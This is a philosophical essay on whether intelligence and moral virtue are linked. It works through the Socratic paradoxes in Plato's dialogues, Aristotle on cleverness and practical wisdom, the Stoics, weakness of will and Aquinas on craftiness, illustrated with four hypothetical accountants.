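# Intelligence and moral virtue: whether they are linked, and how old the idea of a link is

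## What intelligence, cleverness, wisdom and virtue mean here

Whether intelligence has anything to do with being a good person is an old question in ethics. Socrates thought that the virtues were forms of knowledge. Aristotle tied goodness to wisdom but allowed that a bad man could be clever. Others hold that intelligence and goodness are independent, or that cleverness makes people worse. Psychologists joined the argument once they had intelligence tests. People now also disagree about when and where the idea of a link began.

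Whether intelligence and morality are linked depends a good deal on what the two words mean, and neither has a settled meaning. Greenberg (2010) made this point about morality when a member of the public asked whether the two correlate. If being moral is largely a matter of reflection, as it arguably was for Plato and Leibniz, then a more intelligent person has at least the capacity to be more moral. If it is a matter of following the law, as the seventeenth-century jurist Pufendorf thought, or of good habits, then the ability to reflect might have nothing to do with it.

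### Intelligence and cleverness

Intelligence is the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems, and people have it in different degrees. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 experts, gives a similar definition: "a very general mental capability" that includes planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Of the 100 researchers who answered the invitation to sign, 48 declined, and four of those rejected the concept of general intelligence. The philosopher Antony (2006) leaves open whether a single faculty serves in every domain, and speaks only of "school intelligence", the kind that IQ tests measure.

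According to Gottfredson's statement, intelligence tests do not measure character and are not intended to. A person with a high score may therefore be honest or dishonest. If scores and honest conduct are linked, that is an empirical finding about people, not a consequence of how intelligence is defined.

Cleverness is narrower. It is skill at achieving whatever aim we have set ourselves, an idea that comes from Aristotle's account of *deinotes* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. We praise this skill when the aim is noble, but when the aim is bad it is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation and "ruthless" in another. Ordinary English is looser, and the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary lists "intelligent" as a synonym for *clever*.

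Some modern definitions of intelligence are really definitions of cleverness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper about what artificial agents might want, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. From this definition he argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He deliberately sets aside a richer notion of rationality, in which some desires are irrational in themselves. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who counts good judgement about ends as part of intelligence will reject the orthogonality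 thesis, but their disagreement with Bostrom may be about little more than the meaning of the word.

### Practical wisdom and moral virtue

Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the ability to judge well what to do, including which ends are worth having. Aristotle noticed that people can have other kinds of intellectual excellence without it. A young man can be a fine mathematician, but nobody expects him to have practical wisdom, because that takes long experience of particular cases. Thales and Anaxagoras knew difficult and admirable things but did not know what was to their own advantage. Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from craft. A craftsman who errs on purpose is better at the craft than one who cannot help it, whereas someone who errs on purpose in matters of practical wisdom is worse than someone who errs unintentionally. This is one of Aristotle's reasons for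 classing practical wisdom as a virtue and not as a technique.

Psychologists who study wisdom also include ethics in its definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes wisdom as the judicious use of knowledge, "guided by ethical principles", though researchers still disagree about whether empathy, for instance, is part of wisdom or separate from it. Since the definition already includes ethics, it would be unsurprising to find that wise people are good. The open question is whether virtue is linked to intelligence or cleverness, whose definitions leave ethics out.

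Moral virtue is a settled disposition to want, feel and do what is good, such as honesty or kindness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), someone who deals honestly because it benefits them, or because they fear being caught, does not have the virtue of honesty. An honest person refuses to cheat because it would be cheating. Virtue comes in degrees, and most decent people have blind spots. It is also reckless to credit somebody with a virtue after one good act, or even several similar ones, without knowing their reasons. Virtue is therefore much harder to measure than intelligence, because court records and laboratory tests show what people did but provide at most weak evidence of why.

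### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A good person has both moral competence, which is the ability to know, predict and explain what is right or wrong, and moral motivation, which is caring about doing what is right. Definitions of moral competence vary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations, and mentions a stronger sense that also includes motivation and concern for others. The narrow sense is more useful for a question about intelligence because it leaves open whether somebody could have moral competence without caring about doing what is right.

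Moral judgement and motivation usually go together. A person who judges that she ought to keep a promise feels some motivation to keep it, and if she changes her mind, her motivation changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a possible exception, the "amoralist", who seems to make moral judgements like anyone else but is indifferent to them. Psychopathic people may come close to this, since one explanation in *Rational, emotional, or both?* is that they can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it.

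People can also have good will and general intelligence and still handle moral problems badly. Morton (2006), in *Moral Incompetence*, describes a professor, Ruth, who has to tell a student that he has passed an oral exam but that the committee doubts he is cut out for research. She means to be kind, but she blurts it out, reassures him about law school, then remembers that she has a class to teach and leaves. He falls into a dangerous depression. If this sort of thing keeps happening to her, Morton argues, she lacks neither good will nor general thinking power, but the particular combinations of abilities that moral problems call for. In the same way, some people with decent balance and coordination fall off a unicycle every time. *Moral Competence and Mental Disorder* similarly treats moral competence as practical knowledge that is rooted in routine and habit and does not reduce to intellectual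 skill.

So intelligence might make a difference in at least two places, and a difference in one need not carry over to the other. The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour further, into noticing what is morally at stake, working out the right act, intending to do it and doing it. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) cites a study in which You and Bebeau tested students on all four and found no correlation between a student's competence in one and in another. A single study of students cannot settle the matter, but if the result held generally, we could infer very little about whether intelligent people behave better from evidence that they reason better about moral problems.

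### How the two might be related

Intellectualism is the philosophical view that virtue is knowledge of what is good, and that nobody does wrong knowingly. This is the closest possible link, since virtue and this knowledge are then the same thing. An intellectualist need not think that a high IQ makes a person virtuous, since a high IQ is not knowledge of what is good.

A weaker view is that virtue requires some intelligence. Aristotle compared good natural impulses without reason to a strong body without sight, which stumbles more heavily because it is strong. The requirement could be a minimum, and intelligence above it might add nothing to virtue. This weaker view is also compatible with Aristotle's claim that cleverness becomes wisdom only in a good person.

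Intelligence might instead cause virtue, so that people who think better become morally better over time. A weaker claim is that the two are merely correlated, so that intelligent people are somewhat more virtuous on average, for whatever reason, with many exceptions.

The independence view is that how good someone is does not depend on how intelligent they are. On a modest reading, this means that any combination of intelligence and character is possible. On a bolder reading, it means that the two are not even correlated. Evidence of a correlation would refute only the bolder reading.

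The last position is opposition, the view that cleverness endangers goodness. The phrase "too clever by half", which the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary glosses as "it annoys me or makes me suspicious", suggests that this is also an everyday opinion. For AI, however, Myers and Everett describe the opposite unspoken assumption in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*.

Several of these can be true together. Antony thinks that intelligence helps people who sincerely try to be good, because it lets them make their principles consistent and think clearly about complicated matters, but that it hinders selfish and cruel people by giving them clever excuses. The average effect across both groups could then be zero even though intelligence affected everyone.

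### Conceptual, empirical and historical claims

People who argue about the link often confuse three different claims. A conceptual claim is about what must or can be so, given what the words mean. One coherent example of a brilliant villain, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute the claim that intelligence must bring virtue. An empirical claim is about how people actually are. A single real villain doesn't refute a claim about averages, and an imaginary one isn't evidence. A historical claim is about who believed in a link and since when, and the evidence for it is in old texts.

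Greenberg's questioner moved from the ability to be moral to moral conduct, saying that it "seems logical" that intelligence would give people a greater ability to be moral, but that everyday life shows no firm correlation. These claims are compatible, because an ability that people fail to use would not show in their conduct. Greenberg observes that such cases may show a fault in one's theory of morality or merely in somebody's performance.

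Bostrom's thesis is a conceptual claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Gottfredson's statement includes an empirical claim, that IQ has a "modest but consistent" relation to law-abidingness. Both can be right, because a correlation among human beings does not rule out the possibility of a superbly intelligent agent that cares only about counting grains of sand.

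The age of the idea is also a separate question from whether the link exists. Intelligence and goodness could be linked even if nobody noticed before 1850, and a belief in the link could be false even if every culture had always held it. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) argues that "intelligence" was a marginal word in English until the late nineteenth century and came into wide use along with eugenics, though Cave adds that this past does not discredit all mental testing. The idea may be older than the word, since Cave finds Aristotle ranking people by their powers of reason.

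### Four accountants

Suppose four accountants work for employers who ask them to hide a loss from the bank. The first is clever and honest, so she sees at once how to do it but refuses. The second is clever and dishonest, and moves the loss into a subsidiary, where the bank never finds it. The third is slow and honest. He needs a while to understand what his employer wants, then also refuses. The fourth is slow and dishonest, and forges an invoice dated on a day the supplier was closed.

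| View | Clever, honest | Clever, crooked | Slow, honest | Slow, crooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary | Misdescribed: ignorant of what matters | Misdescribed: knows what matters | Ordinary |
| Virtue requires some intelligence | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary above the threshold, impossible below it | Ordinary |
| Intelligence produces virtue | Ordinary | Rare | Rare | Ordinary |
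| Correlation without necessity | Ordinary | Somewhat rarer | Somewhat rarer | Ordinary |
| Independence | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Opposition | Rare | Ordinary | Ordinary | Rare |

"Honest" has to mean having the virtue of honesty. If the first accountant refuses only because she expects an audit, she counts as dishonest, even though nobody could tell from her books.

The rows for production and correlation differ only in strength, so counting honest accountants can't show which one holds. Suppose 92 of every 100 clever accountants are honest, and 88 of every 100 slow ones. Cleverness may have made the difference, or a comfortable upbringing may have produced both the cleverness and the honesty. Either way, eight of every 100 clever accountants are dishonest, and most slow ones are honest.

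Counting crooks can also mislead if the clever ones are caught less often. Suppose each hundred contains ten crooks, and auditors catch two of the clever ones and six of the slow ones. Court records will then list three times as many slow crooks as clever ones, though intelligence made no difference to honesty. An answer on AskPhilosophers raises the same worry about prisons, where less intelligent people may be overrepresented only because intelligent people are better at escaping the penalties and at rationalising what they do.

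Someone who holds the identity view won't be troubled by any count of cases. They will agree that the second accountant is quick with figures but deny that she knows what is good, because if she did, she would not have hidden the loss. That reply is either an insight or a way of making the view impossible to refute, depending on what sort of knowledge she is supposed to lack.

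## The view that virtue is a kind of knowledge

The clever, dishonest accountant knows how to hide a loss from the bank, so an intellectualist has to explain what she does not know. The classic explanation comes from Plato's dialogues, in which the main speaker is usually Socrates. Socrates wrote nothing, and scholars disagree about how closely Plato's character resembles the man, so "Socrates" here means the character. He argues that virtue is knowledge and that nobody does wrong willingly. Both claims are hard to believe, and philosophers call them the Socratic paradoxes, although neither is contradictory, as Hannan (2021) points out in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*.

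### Wrongdoing as a mistake in measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues with Protagoras, a sophist (paid teacher) who claims to teach virtue. Protagoras thinks a man can be thoroughly ignorant and unjust and still be very brave. Before attacking this view, Socrates challenges a more general one. Most people believe a man can know what is best and do something else because anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear overcomes him. They think of knowledge as a sort of slave that any other force can drag about.

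Socrates begins with what people mean when they call a pleasure bad. When someone overeats or drinks too much, though he knows he shouldn't, most people would say this is bad because it leads to disease and poverty later, not because it is enjoyable now. Military service and surgery are painful, but people call them good because they later bring benefits such as health or the safety of the city. So when people call things good or bad, they are adding up pleasures and pains over time. Socrates challenges them to name any other standard, and Protagoras agrees that they can't.

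If "pleasant" and "good" are two names for one thing, we can swap them. "He did what was bad, knowing it was bad, because pleasure overcame him" then ends with "because the good overcame him", and Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. The good that overcame the man must have been smaller than the bad that came with it, since otherwise he would have made no mistake. He therefore accepted a greater evil for a lesser good, and it is hard to see why anyone who saw both amounts would do that.

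Socrates's explanation is that pleasures and pains, like visible objects, look bigger when they are close. Suppose that another drink tonight would bring five units of pleasure, and tomorrow's hangover eight units of pain. Because the hangover is further away, it looks to the drinker like only three units, so he has the drink. He wants what is best for himself and compares the two figures correctly, but he has underestimated the pain. With an "art of measurement" he would have judged it accurately and refused the drink. What people call being overcome by pleasure is therefore a kind of ignorance, and Plato has Socrates conclude that it is not in human nature to go willingly after what one thinks is bad.

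Socrates then argues that courage is knowledge as well. Cowards refuse to go to war. But Protagoras has agreed that going to war is honourable, that honourable things are good, and that good things are pleasant. Cowards therefore turn down the better and pleasanter option, which they would not do if they recognised it. So they must be ignorant of what is dreadful, and courage must be knowledge of what is and is not dreadful. Protagoras nods more and more reluctantly and finally stops answering.

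The argument is more convincing about drinking too much than about going to war, because it assumes that all goods can be measured on a single scale. If loyalty and pleasure are different kinds of good, it is not absurd to say that a man knows loyalty matters more but gives in to a pleasure anyway. Socrates may not accept the premise himself. According to *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he opposes hedonism elsewhere and may be using it here to trap Protagoras, but scholars have reached no consensus. An intellectualist could measure goodness by something other than pleasure. But the argument would still need the assumption that people always choose whatever they judge to be best overall, which anyone who believes in weakness of will denies.

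Another difficulty matters more for morality, which is that the accountant harms the bank, while the drinker harms only himself. Even if nobody knowingly chooses what is worse for themselves, people could still knowingly cheat unless cheating is always worse for the cheat. Socrates thinks it is. In the *Crito*, where he refuses to escape from prison, he holds that doing wrong damages the soul, which matters more to us than the body. On this view, the accountant doesn't know that the fraud is damaging her soul. If intellectualists can't make this plausible, their theory explains why people act imprudently but doesn't explain vice.

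### Nobody wants what they know to be bad

Socrates reaches a similar conclusion in Plato's *Meno* (also in Lamb's 1924 translation), without weighing any pleasures. Meno says that some people desire bad things, and that some of these know the things are bad. Socrates asks whether such people think the bad things will benefit them. Those who do are mistaken, and they really desire something good. The others know that the bad things will harm them. But people are miserable in proportion to the harm they suffer, and nobody wants to be miserable. Meno concedes that nobody desires what is bad.

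It follows that everyone wants what is good, so wanting it can't be what makes one person better than another. If people differ in virtue, Socrates says, they must differ in ability. Meno agrees that virtue is the ability to get good things, by which he means health, gold, silver and high office. Socrates then asks whether getting gold unjustly still counts as virtue, and Meno says it would be vice. Cleverness is roughly the ability to get what you want, so the *Meno* contains an argument that cleverness on its own is not virtue.

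The reasoning about desire seems to have a gap. A smoker can want a cigarette and know that cigarettes are harmful without wanting the harm. Socrates might reply that if she fully appreciated the harm, she would no longer want the cigarette, or at least would not choose it. But that reply relies on the claim about the power of knowledge that he defends in the *Protagoras*, so the *Meno* gives that claim little independent support.

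### The able liar and the truthful man

The view that virtue is knowledge is awkward because people who know how to do a thing well usually also know how to do it badly. Plato explores this problem in the *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926). Hippias, a sophist who boasts of his arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and memory, has been lecturing on Homer, and he thinks that Achilles is honest and Odysseus a wily liar. Socrates asks whether liars deceive people through foolishness or through intelligence, and Hippias says intelligence. When Socrates concludes that liars are intelligent, Hippias replies, "Yes, by Zeus, too much so," and adds that they do harm because they know very well what they are doing.

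Socrates asks Hippias what three times seven hundred is. Someone who is bad at arithmetic and wants to give a false answer might say 2,100 by accident. Only someone who knows the answer can be sure of avoiding it every time, and he can also be sure of giving it. So the good mathematician is both the best liar and the best truth-teller about arithmetic. The same is true of geometry and astronomy, and Hippias can't think of a field where it isn't. Socrates infers that Achilles and Odysseus are not opposites after all.

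Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As ΌΔυνατός in the Hippias Minor*, defends this argument against the natural objection that being able to lie doesn't make somebody a liar. Weiss answers that "false" here always means "skilled at speaking falsely", as Hippias has agreed, so the reasoning is valid. That seems right, but it means Socrates has shown only that two skills are the same skill, and not whether we should trust the person who has it.

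Hippias tries another defence of Achilles. Achilles tells Odysseus he will sail home in the morning and then tells Ajax he will stay, but Hippias says he doesn't mean to deceive anyone, whereas Odysseus lies on purpose. Socrates replies that Odysseus is then the better man. He argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't help it, that a voice that sings out of tune on purpose is better than one that does so by accident, and that we would rather have feet that limp only when we choose. Hippias agrees, and accepts the same for archers, doctors and musicians, but he balks when Socrates applies it to people who do wrong. He objects that we forgive those who do harm unknowingly, and that the laws are much harsher on those who do it deliberately.

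Socrates also argues that justice must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both, so the abler and wiser soul is more just. But the abler soul is also the one that does wrong on purpose when it does wrong. Therefore the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either.

Most interpreters emphasize the words "if there be such a man". If nobody does wrong willingly, there is no such man, and the conclusion is harmless. On this reading, Socrates believed all along that nobody does wrong willingly, and the dialogue shows what goes wrong for people who don't believe it. Hannan thinks Socrates is not yet committed to this paradox. Socrates says that he wavers, and Hannan believes him. On Hannan's reading, Socrates is impressed by the runners and archers, but also by Hippias's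 remark about forgiveness, and the paradox attracts him because it would let him keep both. *Socrates′ Defense of Polytropic Odysseus* (2002) dissents, taking Socrates to be arguing in earnest for Odysseus. Others think that Socrates slides from "good at something" to "morally good". Weiss rejects that charge, but mentions a suggestion by the historian Theodor Gomperz that the whole argument is meant to reduce to absurdity the idea that action involves only knowledge, since the choice of ends matters too.

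An intellectualist can answer Gomperz. A runner who throws a race does it for something she wants more, perhaps a bribe. People can misuse any ordinary skill in this way, because they can always want something other than what the skill is for. But if everybody wants what is good, as Socrates argued in the *Meno*, then nobody who knows what is good has any further aim for which to misuse that knowledge. If the premise about desire is false, however, the *Hippias Minor* becomes a serious problem, because a person who knew everything about goodness could be the most capable wrongdoer of all. Aristotle instead concluded from the same comparison that practical wisdom is not a craft.

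### The clever rogue

Plato thought that clever people could be bad. In the *Republic*, Socrates compares the mind to an eye that can already see but may be pointing the wrong way. He rejects the claim of some teachers that they can put knowledge into a soul, as if putting sight into blind eyes. Other virtues, he says, come from habit and practice, but the power of thought never goes away, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on its direction. His evidence is people who are called bad but smart. Such a person's soul sees sharply whatever interests it, and "the sharper its sight the more mischief it accomplishes", in Paul Shorey's translation from the 1930s. Benjamin Jowett's older translation uses the phrase "clever rogue" for this kind of man.

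A clever rogue can exist even if virtue is knowledge, because he lacks the relevant knowledge. He knows how to get money or power, as a dishonest accountant does, but he has never looked at what is good, and Socrates says that no one can act wisely without having seen it. The rogue uses his intelligence to pursue the aims he already has, and he would have seen the good just as clearly if he had directed the same intelligence towards it.

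But the *Republic* also complicates the theory, because the rogue lacks more than information. Socrates says that food, gluttony and similar pleasures hang on the soul like lead weights and pull its gaze downwards, and that somebody would have had to cut them away in childhood. The whole soul has to turn, not just the part that thinks. So even if knowing the good is enough to make a person good, we may need well-trained desires before we can know it. In the *Protagoras*, by contrast, the drinker seemed to need only a better grasp of magnitudes.

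The eye comparison may also make natural intelligence relevant to virtue again. Shorey notes that Plato thinks teachers can drill people into ordinary morality, but that intelligence is a fixed gift of nature. If so, only people who are intelligent enough can reach the highest kind of virtue, and they can also do the most damage.

### One knowledge and very few wise people

In the *Laches*, a general named Nicias proposes that courage is knowledge of what to fear and what to be confident about. Socrates takes this to mean knowledge of future goods and evils. He argues that nobody could know about these without also knowing about past and present ones, so the courageous person would have to understand good and evil in general, which would be the whole of virtue. *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* describes two readings of this idea. Gregory Vlastos thought Socrates meant that whoever has one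 virtue has them all, while others think he made the stronger claim that all the virtues share a single essence.

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, built their ethics on the idea that virtue is knowledge of what is good, what is bad and what is neither. They saw courage as this knowledge applied to what we have to endure, and justice as the same knowledge applied to what we owe other people. They disagreed about whether the virtues were one thing with several names or several branches of knowledge with common principles, but they agreed that nobody can have one virtue without the rest. For example, a soldier can't know whether he should stand his ground unless he knows whether his cause is just.

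They also held that virtue has no degrees. A person who is nearly wise is still not wise, just as somebody an arm's length below the surface of the sea drowns as surely as somebody at the bottom. The Stoics admitted that wise people were extraordinarily rare, perhaps as rare as the phoenix. This makes the theory consistent, because learned people who behave badly are no longer counterexamples, but it also makes the theory less useful for understanding the people we actually meet. All four accountants are almost certainly fools by this standard, including the two honest ones. The Stoics did allow that some people are making progress, and for practical purposes the difference between an honest accountant and a crooked one would have to be a difference in progress.

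### Weakness of will

Most people reject intellectualism because they think they have knowingly done wrong. A man on a diet, for example, might eat a second slice of cake while saying that he shouldn't. This looks like a plain case of weakness of will, in which he acts against his own judgement of what is best.

Socrates denies that the man who eats the cake has knowledge, though not that appetite has something to do with his eating it. Knowledge in this sense demands more than having read that cake is fattening, and is closer to a navigator's mastery of navigation. We expect a competent navigator to steer correctly in a storm, and if fear makes him steer onto the rocks, we may well decide that he was less competent than he seemed. Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025) defends Socrates along these lines in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato’s Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*. Someone who knows how good each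 option is, however near or distant in time, can plausibly be expected to act on that knowledge even when she strongly desires something else.

This reply is not quite enough, because Socrates also says that anyone who merely *thinks* another course is better will take it if he is free to. The dieter may lack knowledge, but he surely has an opinion, so Socrates needs to add that the opinion changes. An hour ago the man thought he should refuse the cake. When the plate is in front of him, the cake looks bigger and his health looks smaller, and he briefly thinks one slice is worth it. When he says he shouldn't, he is only remembering what he thought before. This describes many lapses well, but probably not all, since people sometimes report that they knew at the time they were making a mistake, and we would need a reason to disbelieve them.

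The argument can also become circular. If our only evidence that the dieter lacked knowledge is that he ate the cake, then no behaviour could ever count against the theory. An intellectualist needs a test of knowledge that doesn't depend on how the person behaves, and Socrates has one. He thinks experts should be able to name their teachers and pupils, show that they have mastered the whole of their subject, and give an account of it that survives questioning. We could in principle find people who pass this test on the subject of good and evil and see whether they ever do wrong, but nobody in these dialogues passes. A doctor who can recite the risks of smoking and smokes anyway is a hard case, but an intellectualist can say that the doctor is an expert on lungs and not on what is worth having in life.

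Plato seems to have thought that the original theory needed changes. In the *Protagoras* the soul is a unity, but in the *Republic* it has parts that can conflict, which allows for a struggle between reason and appetite. He still kept the claim that nobody does wrong willingly, which also appears in the *Laws*, one of his last works. Socrates uses this idea at his trial, where he says that if he has corrupted the young he did so unwillingly, and that his accuser should have taught him better instead of taking him to court. If wrongdoing is always a kind of ignorance, the same advice applies to wrongdoers in general. Weakness of will is also a test case for modern theories of whether a moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it.

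### Which knowledge makes a person good

This view doesn't imply that people with high test scores are virtuous. In the *Meno*, Socrates lists intelligence and memory beside courage and temperance as good qualities of the soul, and says that any of them can do harm if the person lacks sense. Boldness without sense gets people hurt, and what someone has quickly learned is harmful if they use it foolishly. Only wisdom makes these qualities beneficial, so virtue must be "either wholly or partly wisdom". Intelligence is therefore one of the things that wisdom has to guide. Hippias, who knows astronomy and makes his own sandals, would presumably have done very well on an intelligence test, but he can't explain why an honest man is better than a liar.

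This knowledge is also unlike most school subjects, since it is hard to find anyone who teaches it. Socrates says we would send Meno to the doctors if he wanted to be a doctor, and to the cobblers if he wanted to be a cobbler, but he has looked for teachers of virtue and never found one. This worries him, because if virtue were knowledge it ought to be teachable. At the end of the *Protagoras*, he notices that he and Protagoras have changed places. Socrates doubted that anyone could teach virtue but has been insisting that it is knowledge, while Protagoras, who teaches it for a living, has been denying this.

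Socrates is a difficult case for his own theory. He says that he does not know what virtue is, and in the *Laches* he and two generals fail to define courage. Yet Laches, one of the generals, remembered how brave Socrates was when the Athenian army fled from Delium. Some scholars think that Socrates was being ironic and knew more than he admitted. If he was sincere, either he was brave without the knowledge that is supposed to be courage, or he had that knowledge and could not put it into words.

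## Aristotle's view that cleverness becomes wisdom only in a good person

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues are forms of practical wisdom, but right to think that nobody can have them without it. Aristotle also holds that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good. If an accountant commits fraud, Socrates would say she does it because she doesn't know what is good. Aristotle can agree that she is ignorant, but he thinks her bad character keeps her that way.

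### Why a villain can't be wise

Aristotle begins by asking whether practical wisdom is any use. Studying medicine doesn't make us healthy, so knowing what is just may not make us act justly. People who are already good seem not to need the knowledge, and everyone else could ask someone wise, just as sick people see a doctor instead of studying medicine.

He answers that being good takes more than doing the right things. Someone can obey the law unwillingly, or by accident, or for some ulterior reason, whereas a good person chooses just acts for their own sake. That requires both a right aim and the ability to carry it out. Aristotle's argument about this ability goes roughly as follows:

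1. Cleverness can reach any target, good or bad.
2. It deserves praise only when the target is noble, so practical wisdom, though it needs cleverness, is not the same thing.
3. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of the goal, of the form "since the best thing is such-and-such".
4. Only a good person sees the goal correctly, because vice distorts our view of it.
5. Practical wisdom includes seeing the goal correctly.
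6. Therefore nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Aristotle doesn't state the fifth step here, but earlier in the same book he defines practical wisdom as a disposition to grasp the truth about what is good for human beings, which means nearly the same thing.

The clever, dishonest accountant might reason that money is the best thing in life, that her bonus depends on this year's figures, and that a subsidiary would hide the loss. If money were the best thing in life, the rest of her reasoning would be correct. Her honest colleague reasons just as quickly but starts from a better view of what matters, and the two would get the same mark on a test of reasoning.

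The most important step in Aristotle's argument is his claim that vice distorts our view of the goal. He thinks this distortion is selective. Years of indulgence won't make a man misjudge the angles of a triangle, but they can stop him from seeing what he ought to aim at. This explains how someone can be both brilliant and wicked. It also suggests why such a person may not notice the fault in their judgement, since it works well on everything else.

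Weakness of will is a problem for the claim that people without virtue cannot see what is good. Aristotle accepts, against Socrates, that people sometimes act against a correct view of what is best, and he says that the weak-willed person still has the right starting point. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a paper from the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, suggests that the wise person must see the goal differently, perhaps by holding to it steadily as well as understanding what makes it worth having. For example, a man who has decided not to sleep with somebody's wife may still be very clever at arranging the affair when he gives in. He has cleverness and, in a sense, the right aim, but he doesn't have practical wisdom. This reading preserves the conclusion that practical wisdom requires virtue, but it weakens the claim about seeing the good. Aristotle can now say only that people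 without virtue don't grasp what is good as firmly or as fully as a good person does.

### Good impulses without judgement

Some people seem to be brave or fair-minded from birth. Aristotle calls such dispositions natural virtues and thinks that even children and wild animals have them. Without reason they can do harm, so he compares them to a strong body that can't see.

Suppose a man who is generous by nature gives his brother money whenever he asks, and the brother gambles it away. A stingier man would have done less damage. If the generous man comes to understand what his brother actually needs, he will be much the same person as before, but his generosity will now be a virtue in the strict sense. Natural virtue needs good judgement to become full virtue, much as cleverness needs good character to become practical wisdom.

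Most people in Aristotle's day defined virtue as a state "in accordance with right reason". He thought this needed a small correction, because the virtuous person must have that reason himself, not just follow someone else's judgement. If a generous man's wife tells him each time how much to give, he will give the right amount, but by using her wisdom rather than his own.

In Aristotle's view, goodness and wisdom each depend on the other, but this is not a vicious circle because people can develop both gradually. Children begin with some natural virtue and some ability to think, and a little progress in either can help with the other. For example, someone who has learned not to panic can look at a dangerous situation for longer, and will then judge better when to run. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later contrasted this close tie between character and intelligence with modern habits of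 thought.

Aristotle also thought, as the Stoics did, that anyone with one full virtue has them all. Each full virtue requires practical wisdom, and practical wisdom requires a good character, which includes all the virtues. Natural virtues, however, can occur separately, so a person can be born brave but greedy.

The argument works only if a single vice is enough to spoil practical wisdom, which isn't obvious. If pleasure can ruin our judgement about how to live without affecting our geometry, cowardice might ruin our judgement about danger without affecting our judgement about money. A timid man could still divide his mother's estate fairly. Aristotle might reply that decisions about money can involve danger. If the man's sister threatens him, fear may make her unreasonable demands look like a fair compromise, in which case he was fair only as long as he felt safe. This is a good reason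 to think that a serious fault makes a person's other virtues less reliable. It is a weaker reason to think that the person has no real virtues, a conclusion that would apply to nearly everyone we admire.

### What a good person needs to know

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted most of this account, and he was more exact about which kinds of intellectual excellence a good person needs. He lists five in a part of the *Summa Theologiae* called *The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*. A person can be good without wisdom (knowledge of the highest causes), science (the ability to prove conclusions) or art (skill at making things), but needs understanding (the grasp of self-evident principles, such as that we should do no evil) and prudence (Aquinas's name for practical wisdom). Moral virtue makes us choose well. It can point us towards the right end, but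 we also need prudence to deliberate about the means, judge between them and act on the judgement.

Aquinas considers the objection that some people are virtuous without being "vigorous in the use of reason". He replies that they need the full use of reason only about the things they have to do virtuously. People who seem simple because they lack worldly cunning may therefore be prudent, and he quotes Jesus's saying about being prudent as serpents and simple as doves. So a farmer who can't follow a proof may still know when a neighbour needs help and how to offer it without embarrassing him. Aquinas still requires some prudence, because strong impulses are dangerous without it. Adapting Aristotle's comparison to a strong body, he compares them to a blind horse, which falls more heavily the faster it runs. Kant also defended the good but dull person, on quite different grounds.

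A person can have wisdom, science or art without being good, but not prudence. Aquinas explains this by distinguishing general principles from particular cases. A married man overcome by desire for a particular woman may see an affair with her as good while still sincerely believing that adultery is wrong. Moral virtue corrects how particular things look to us. A smith doesn't need this correction to judge iron well, because his judgment of iron doesn't depend on what he wants.

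Aquinas uses the same distinction to explain where he thinks Socrates went wrong. Following Aristotle, he says that reason commands our limbs as a master commands slaves who cannot refuse, so a healthy arm goes up when I decide to raise it. If our desires obeyed in the same way, a perfect intellect would be enough to make us good. But he says reason governs desires as a ruler governs free people, who have some right to resist. He grants that nobody sins while they have knowledge, as long as "knowledge" includes using reason properly in the particular choice at hand. This is a large concession to Socrates, but it still allows that someone can know, in the ordinary sense, that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

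### Craftiness as counterfeit prudence

Aristotle's villain uses cleverness for a bad end. Aquinas describes another way of going wrong in *Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*. He compares practical reasoning to an argument, which can have a false conclusion that looks true, or can rest on false premises even when its conclusion happens to be true. Similarly, a person may pursue an end that only seems good, which Aquinas calls "prudence of the flesh" when the person treats bodily goods as the purpose of their whole life. Or a person may be crafty, using "fictitious and counterfeit" means to reach an end, whether good or bad.

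Taking care of one's body is not in itself a fault. A man who watches what he eats to stay healthy, and wants health for a good purpose, does not have prudence of the flesh. If he is too fond of some pleasure but does not arrange his life around it, his sin is minor.

Craftiness, on the other hand, is a sin for Aquinas even when the end is good. An accountant might hide a loss from the bank because the truth would close the factory and put 60 people out of work. Aquinas would not praise her, because she achieves her end by deceiving the bank, although we might have to if we went only by Aristotle's remark that cleverness is praiseworthy when its target is noble. For Aquinas, craftiness proper is thinking up the deception, and guile is carrying it out by words or deeds. Fraud is more particularly carrying it out by deeds, so forging an invoice would be fraud.

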